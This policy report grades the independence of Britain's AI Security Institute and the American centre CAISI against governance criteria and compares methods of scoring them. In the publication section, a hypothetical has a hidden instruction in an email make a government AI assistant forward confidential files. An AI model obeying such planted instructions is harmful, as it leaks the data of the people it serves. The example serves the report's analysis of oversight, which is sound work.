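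A reviewer gives each criterion one of four marks: *met*, *partly met*, *not met* or *open*. A criterion stays open if the evidence is *not public*, because the institute or its government has withheld it, or *not examined*, because it would take a full review to look into it. Neither counts as failure, since an institute that has never published its rules on shareholding may still have good ones.

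The two institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre that was called CAISI until October 2026. The marks are based on public documents and press reports up to early December 2026. A proper review would also include interviews and confidential files, and could change several marks.

### Mandate, leadership and promotion

Neither institute has a founding statute, so neither meets the first criterion. Without a statute in the way, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was able to move the AI Security Institute by announcement in July 2026. He moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and split up the science and technology department that had housed it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). There is no sign that he meant the move as a punishment. At the end of November, the institute's web page for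 de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed it in the old department.

The American centre clearly falls short on the head's position. Its director in April, named as Collin Burns in 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026), lasted less than a week, and no minimum term protected him from dismissal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), for reasons that are not public. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so the centre has a part-time leader who also runs a larger agency.

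The British institute has a more complicated leadership, with two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It also has a vice-chair, Jade Leung, and had a chair, Ian Hogarth, when it changed its name in 2025, according to Security Matters. A reviewer would want to know which of them makes the final decision on a disputed finding, and on what grounds the government could remove that person. This report does not examine either question, so the mark remains undecided.

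Leung's career also bears on promotion. Until the end of September 2026 she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she gave up these full-time jobs for personal reasons, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) includes his tribute and announces that she would also become security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. The taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, is meant to put AI "at the very centre of government" (Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)). Part of its job is to find ways for AI to increase economic growth.

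The institute's new host, the Cabinet Office, has similar aims. When it took over the institute, it also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service. Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

This arrangement does not meet the criterion, because the same minister answers for both testing and promotion, and Japan's experience before 2011 is a reason not to rely on his good intentions. There is still a good case for it. Testers who work near the prime minister can get a warning to the right person in an afternoon, and a security adviser may be the only member of a growth-minded taskforce who tells it to slow down.

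The American centre doesn't meet it either, because its remit makes it industry's main contact in government. When it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI was dominant. The testing may have been fair, but a reader in Jakarta choosing between an American and a Chinese model would have seen the results alongside a statement promoting the American one.

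### Money and staff

The British institute has much more money. The Associated Press reported that its annual budget is eight times the American centre's $10 million, which would be about $80 million, or £60 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. That would cover about two years at the same rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the wider package as a way to expand British AI firms as well as to keep the country safe.

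The package also included an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to defend against biological threats (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)). The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access, but no cash (Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). The government, which tests both companies' models, could therefore receive services from them worth up to twice what it spends on the lab.

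This support is for the lab, whose links to the institute, if any, are not examined here. A reviewer should ask whether the officials who want the credits have any say over the institute's reports. If they don't, the British institute meets the funding criterion.

It is unclear whether the American centre meets the criterion. Its budget of ten million dollars is very small for a body with agreements covering five of the world's largest AI developers, but that doesn't prove it has had to drop important tests. A list of tests that it planned but couldn't afford would settle the matter.

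The question of staff conflicts is open for both institutes. National ethics rules cover their officials, as they cover other civil servants, but this report doesn't examine any further rules on shares or former employers. Both institutes have recruited from developers. Leung had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Such hiring isn't evidence of bias, and few people who have never worked at an AI company know how to test the largest models. It would help to know whether these recruits test their former employers' models and where they go when they leave.

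### Access and choice of tests

On 9 September 2026 it emerged that the British institute had not tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, likewise reported that the company had declined to submit the model. About two weeks later, news emerged that the White House had asked American developers to wait. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the White House's justification, "because they're American companies".

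The order of events matters to a reviewer. If Anthropic made the first decision alone, the institute depends too heavily on a developer's goodwill, and a better agreement might help. If American officials had already asked the company to hold back, no agreement with the company would have been enough, and Britain would need one with the US government. The institute fails the criterion either way, because access stopped within the past year.

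Access has since resumed, but the government doesn't treat it as guaranteed. Narayan said he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

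The American centre's access is also voluntary, but the criterion depends on notice periods and refusals, and the terms of the centre's agreements are not examined here, so the mark stays open. Awkwardly, the British institute does worse partly because journalists have written so much about its troubles. In a full review, assessors would ask both institutes for their agreements and, like bank assessors, record any refusal to show them.

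The British institute's founding statement, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, made the most advanced systems, including open-source ones, the focus of its testing. Its research has since ranged from experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*, to comparisons of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

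The variety suggests that the researchers have a fair amount of freedom, but it doesn't show who approved the work or whether anyone stopped a project, so the criterion is partly met. Developers' ability to withhold models shouldn't lower the mark, because the access criterion already covers it. When bank assessors counted one weakness under two principles in India, the grades became harder to interpret.

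The American centre also partly meets the criterion. Its scientists design their own evaluations, but America's AI Action Plan, a White House document of July 2025, told the centre to evaluate Chinese models. Like an audit office, the centre can accept such requests as long as it chooses the rest of its work. A reviewer would therefore look for tests that it had chosen itself, preferably ones whose results an American developer disliked. (Both institutes have assessed GLM-5.2, so a reviewer could also compare their methods on the same model without asking any developer for permission.)

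### Publication and accountability

On 29 November 2026, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister. They told him that current AI safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published the four-page letter on the government's website the next day.

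The letter is good evidence that the institute can publish material that developers dislike, but weaker evidence that it is independent of ministers. On the day Burnham's office released the letter, he told a parliamentary committee that AI might outpace human control, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The letter supported his case, so he had good reason to publish it.

A finding that embarrassed the government would be a harder test. Suppose the Cabinet Office is about to give an AI assistant to 100,000 civil servants, and the institute finds that a hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant forward confidential files. The institute would meet the criterion if it could publish this as soon as the fault was repaired, without asking the department that had bought the assistant. Without such an example, the mark is *partly met*.

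The American centre doesn't meet the criterion. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why it had stopped releasing its reports, and it still hadn't resumed by November, according to ABC News. A fair reviewer would change the mark if the centre showed that its own managers, not administration officials, had chosen to stop, for example to correct a fault in their methods.

The British institute partly meets the accountability criterion. It publishes much of its research, but it responded poorly to an invitation from Parliament. In July 2026 the House of Commons committee that later published *Guardrails for growth* asked to meet the institute, which took almost two months to reply and then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament"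 (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The criterion is still partly met because handling an invitation badly is not a refusal to answer questions. For the American centre the criterion remains open, because this report does not examine what replies, if any, members of Congress received.

| Criterion | AI Security Institute | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Not met | Not met |
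| Head | Open (not examined) | Not met |
| Funding | Met | Open (not examined) |
| Staff | Open (not examined) | Open (not examined) |
| Secure access | Not met | Open (not examined) |
| Choice of tests | Partly met | Partly met |
| Publication | Partly met | Not met |
| Separation from promotion | Not met | Not met |
| Accountability | Partly met | Open (not examined) |

### Turning marks into a score

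The obvious way to score the institutes is to count *met* as 1, *partly met* as ½ and *not met* as 0, and take the average. Some criteria are open, so a careful reviewer would calculate the average twice, counting all the open criteria first as *not met* and then as *met*. The British institute then scores between 28 and 50 per cent, and the American centre between 6 and 50 per cent. The ranges overlap, so even a reader who accepted every mark in the table couldn't be sure from the scores that the British institute was more independent.

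The scoring rule would matter even if reviewers had answered every question. Suppose two hypothetical institutes each meet seven of the nine criteria. Institute A fails on secure access and staff conflicts, and Institute B fails on legal mandate and accountability. Both have a simple average of 78 per cent (7 ÷ 9), which looks like a comfortable pass.

Now suppose that secure access is a necessary condition, so that an institute without it fails whatever else it does. Institute A fails and Institute B passes, although neither has changed. A milder rule would give access extra weight. If access counts *w* times as much as any other criterion, the scores are:

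Institute A = 7 ÷ (8 + *w*)

Institute B = (6 + *w*) ÷ (8 + *w*)

With a weight of 3, Institute A drops to 64 per cent and Institute B rises to 82 per cent. Institute A would fall below a pass mark of 50 per cent only if the weight, *w*, were greater than 6. Few committees would agree to count one criterion more than six times as heavily as the others, so weighting is a poor substitute for making that criterion a necessary condition.

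A third method is to give each institute two scores, one for independence from developers and one for independence from ministers. Two criteria (staff and access) mainly protect an institute from developers, and three (mandate, head and separation from promotion) mainly protect it from ministers. The other four protect it from both.

| Scoring rule | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 78% | 78% |
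| Access counts three times | 64% | 82% |
| Access is a necessary condition | Fails | Passes |
| Protection from developers (six criteria) | 67% | 83% |
| Protection from ministers (seven criteria) | 100% | 71% |

Reviewers should probably require secure access only for a favourable verdict on an institute's independence *in testing unreleased models*. They could still assess the rest of its work. An institute can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have, but it can do useful work on open models, as the British comparison of hacking abilities shows. If access were required for a favourable overall verdict, nearly every voluntary institute could fail, and readers would then learn very little from the verdict. The grades for bank supervisors' independence already have this problem.

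The choice of necessary condition would also decide which of the two real institutes looked worse. If access were necessary, the British institute would fail and the American centre's result would be unknown. If freedom to publish were necessary, the American centre would fail, and the British institute's result would depend on how the reviewers treated a mark of *partly met*. Governments should therefore settle the rule before anyone sees the marks.

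### How the exercise can go wrong

An institute could meet the wording of a criterion without becoming any more independent. A government might pass a law that gives the head a five-year term and then appoint a loyal party member. An access agreement might guarantee the institute's right to publish "after consultation", and the consultation might then continue indefinitely. Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking for one real example under each criterion, such as a report that the institute published despite an objection. A young institute may have no such examples, in which case reviewers should leave the criterion unscored and not assume that the institute would have resisted pressure.

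Governments could also write the criteria to suit the institutes they already have. British officials might stress budgets and published research, where their institute is strong. American officials might prefer to count agreements with leading developers, since most of those developers are American. The illustrative criteria have this problem too. Their funding criterion follows the bank standard, which the British institute can meet, and not the stricter audit standard, under which an institute could take its budget request directly to parliament. An institute inside a ministry would struggle to meet the audit standard.

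A simple way to check draft criteria is to apply them to an old case with a well-known outcome. Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident, for example, would fail on separation from the promotion of nuclear power. A draft that would have passed that regulator on every criterion should be rewritten from scratch.

The third danger is harder to avoid, because an institute may gain independence from developers by accepting more control from ministers. The Telegraph reported that British testers regained their access in October 2026 partly because Narayan had lobbied for it. The institute now owes its access to a politician as well as to the companies. A legal power to inspect models would overcome the companies' reluctance, but a minister who held that power could decide which models the institute saw. In Washington, closer ties to the White House might make developers less willing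 to refuse the American centre, but the centre might lose its freedom to publish.

If an institute gained secure access but lost the right to publish, a simple average would stay the same and hide the loss. With separate scores for protection from developers and protection from ministers, the first would stay the same and the second would fall by 14 percentage points.

### Objections to having a standard

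Some people will think any standard is premature. In 2026 the British institute changed departments, and the American centre lost two directors and changed its name. Criteria written this winter could be out of date by summer, or could make today's arrangements look permanent. Once governments had settled on what a good voluntary agreement looks like, they might also feel less need to give their testers a legal right of access.

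This is a good argument against detailed rules, such as a fixed number of days with each model, but a weaker one against basic questions, such as whether a minister can stop a report, which still apply after an institute changes its name. An institute can also lose its independence most easily during a reorganisation, because new managers can drop an old practice without having to defend the decision. Criteria can be revised, as the Basel Committee has done with its principles three times since 1997. Governments could call the first version provisional and set a date two years ahead to rewrite it.

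A more practical worry is that strict distance from developers would deprive the institutes of expertise and access. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and counts helping leading companies improve their safety and security among its main tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing first-rate technical people into government on less than private-sector pay. A ban on hiring from developers, or on working with them, would probably ruin the institute.

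The criteria don't contain such a ban. An engineer from OpenAI could join the institute, sell any shares in the company and spend the first year or two testing other developers' models. The drawback is that the newcomer wouldn't be testing OpenAI's models, which they know best, and a small institute might have to make an exception and publish it. Joint research could continue, provided that the people who help a company repair its safeguards don't also judge the repair.

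Access is the more difficult part of the objection, because an institute without legal powers may have to choose between a bad agreement and no model. But a close relationship hasn't guaranteed access either. The British institute has a long relationship with Anthropic and still didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release. A shared standard would also give the institutes more bargaining power. A developer can negotiate its way out of a right to publish when one institute asks for it, but if ten institutes had the same clause, the developer would have fewer friendly testers to turn to. That works only if the institutes keep to the clause when a developer offers one of them exclusive early access to its next model.

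The last objection is that disclosure alone would achieve the same result with less effort. Institutes would publish their budgets, agreements, staff moves and refusals, and readers could judge for themselves. This is probably enough for some matters. If an institute uses free credits only to run a developer's model during a test, readers mainly need to know how much it received and from whom.

But disclosure can't protect an institute from someone who can stop it from publishing. The American centre's silence was public knowledge, but that had not brought its reports back by November. Readers also need a standard to interpret what is disclosed. If an institute disclosed that a developer had held a draft report for 45 days, most people wouldn't know whether that was normal. Under the EU's code of practice, the usual limit for outside evaluators of released models is 30 business days, about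 six weeks, so 45 calendar days would be near the limit and 45 business days well past it.

A compromise would be to let institutes depart from a criterion if they publicly explain why, as companies listed in London may do under the UK Corporate Governance Code. A government might explain that its institute has no statute yet because Parliament has no time for the bill this year. The same explanation four years later would be less convincing, and reviewers could point that out.
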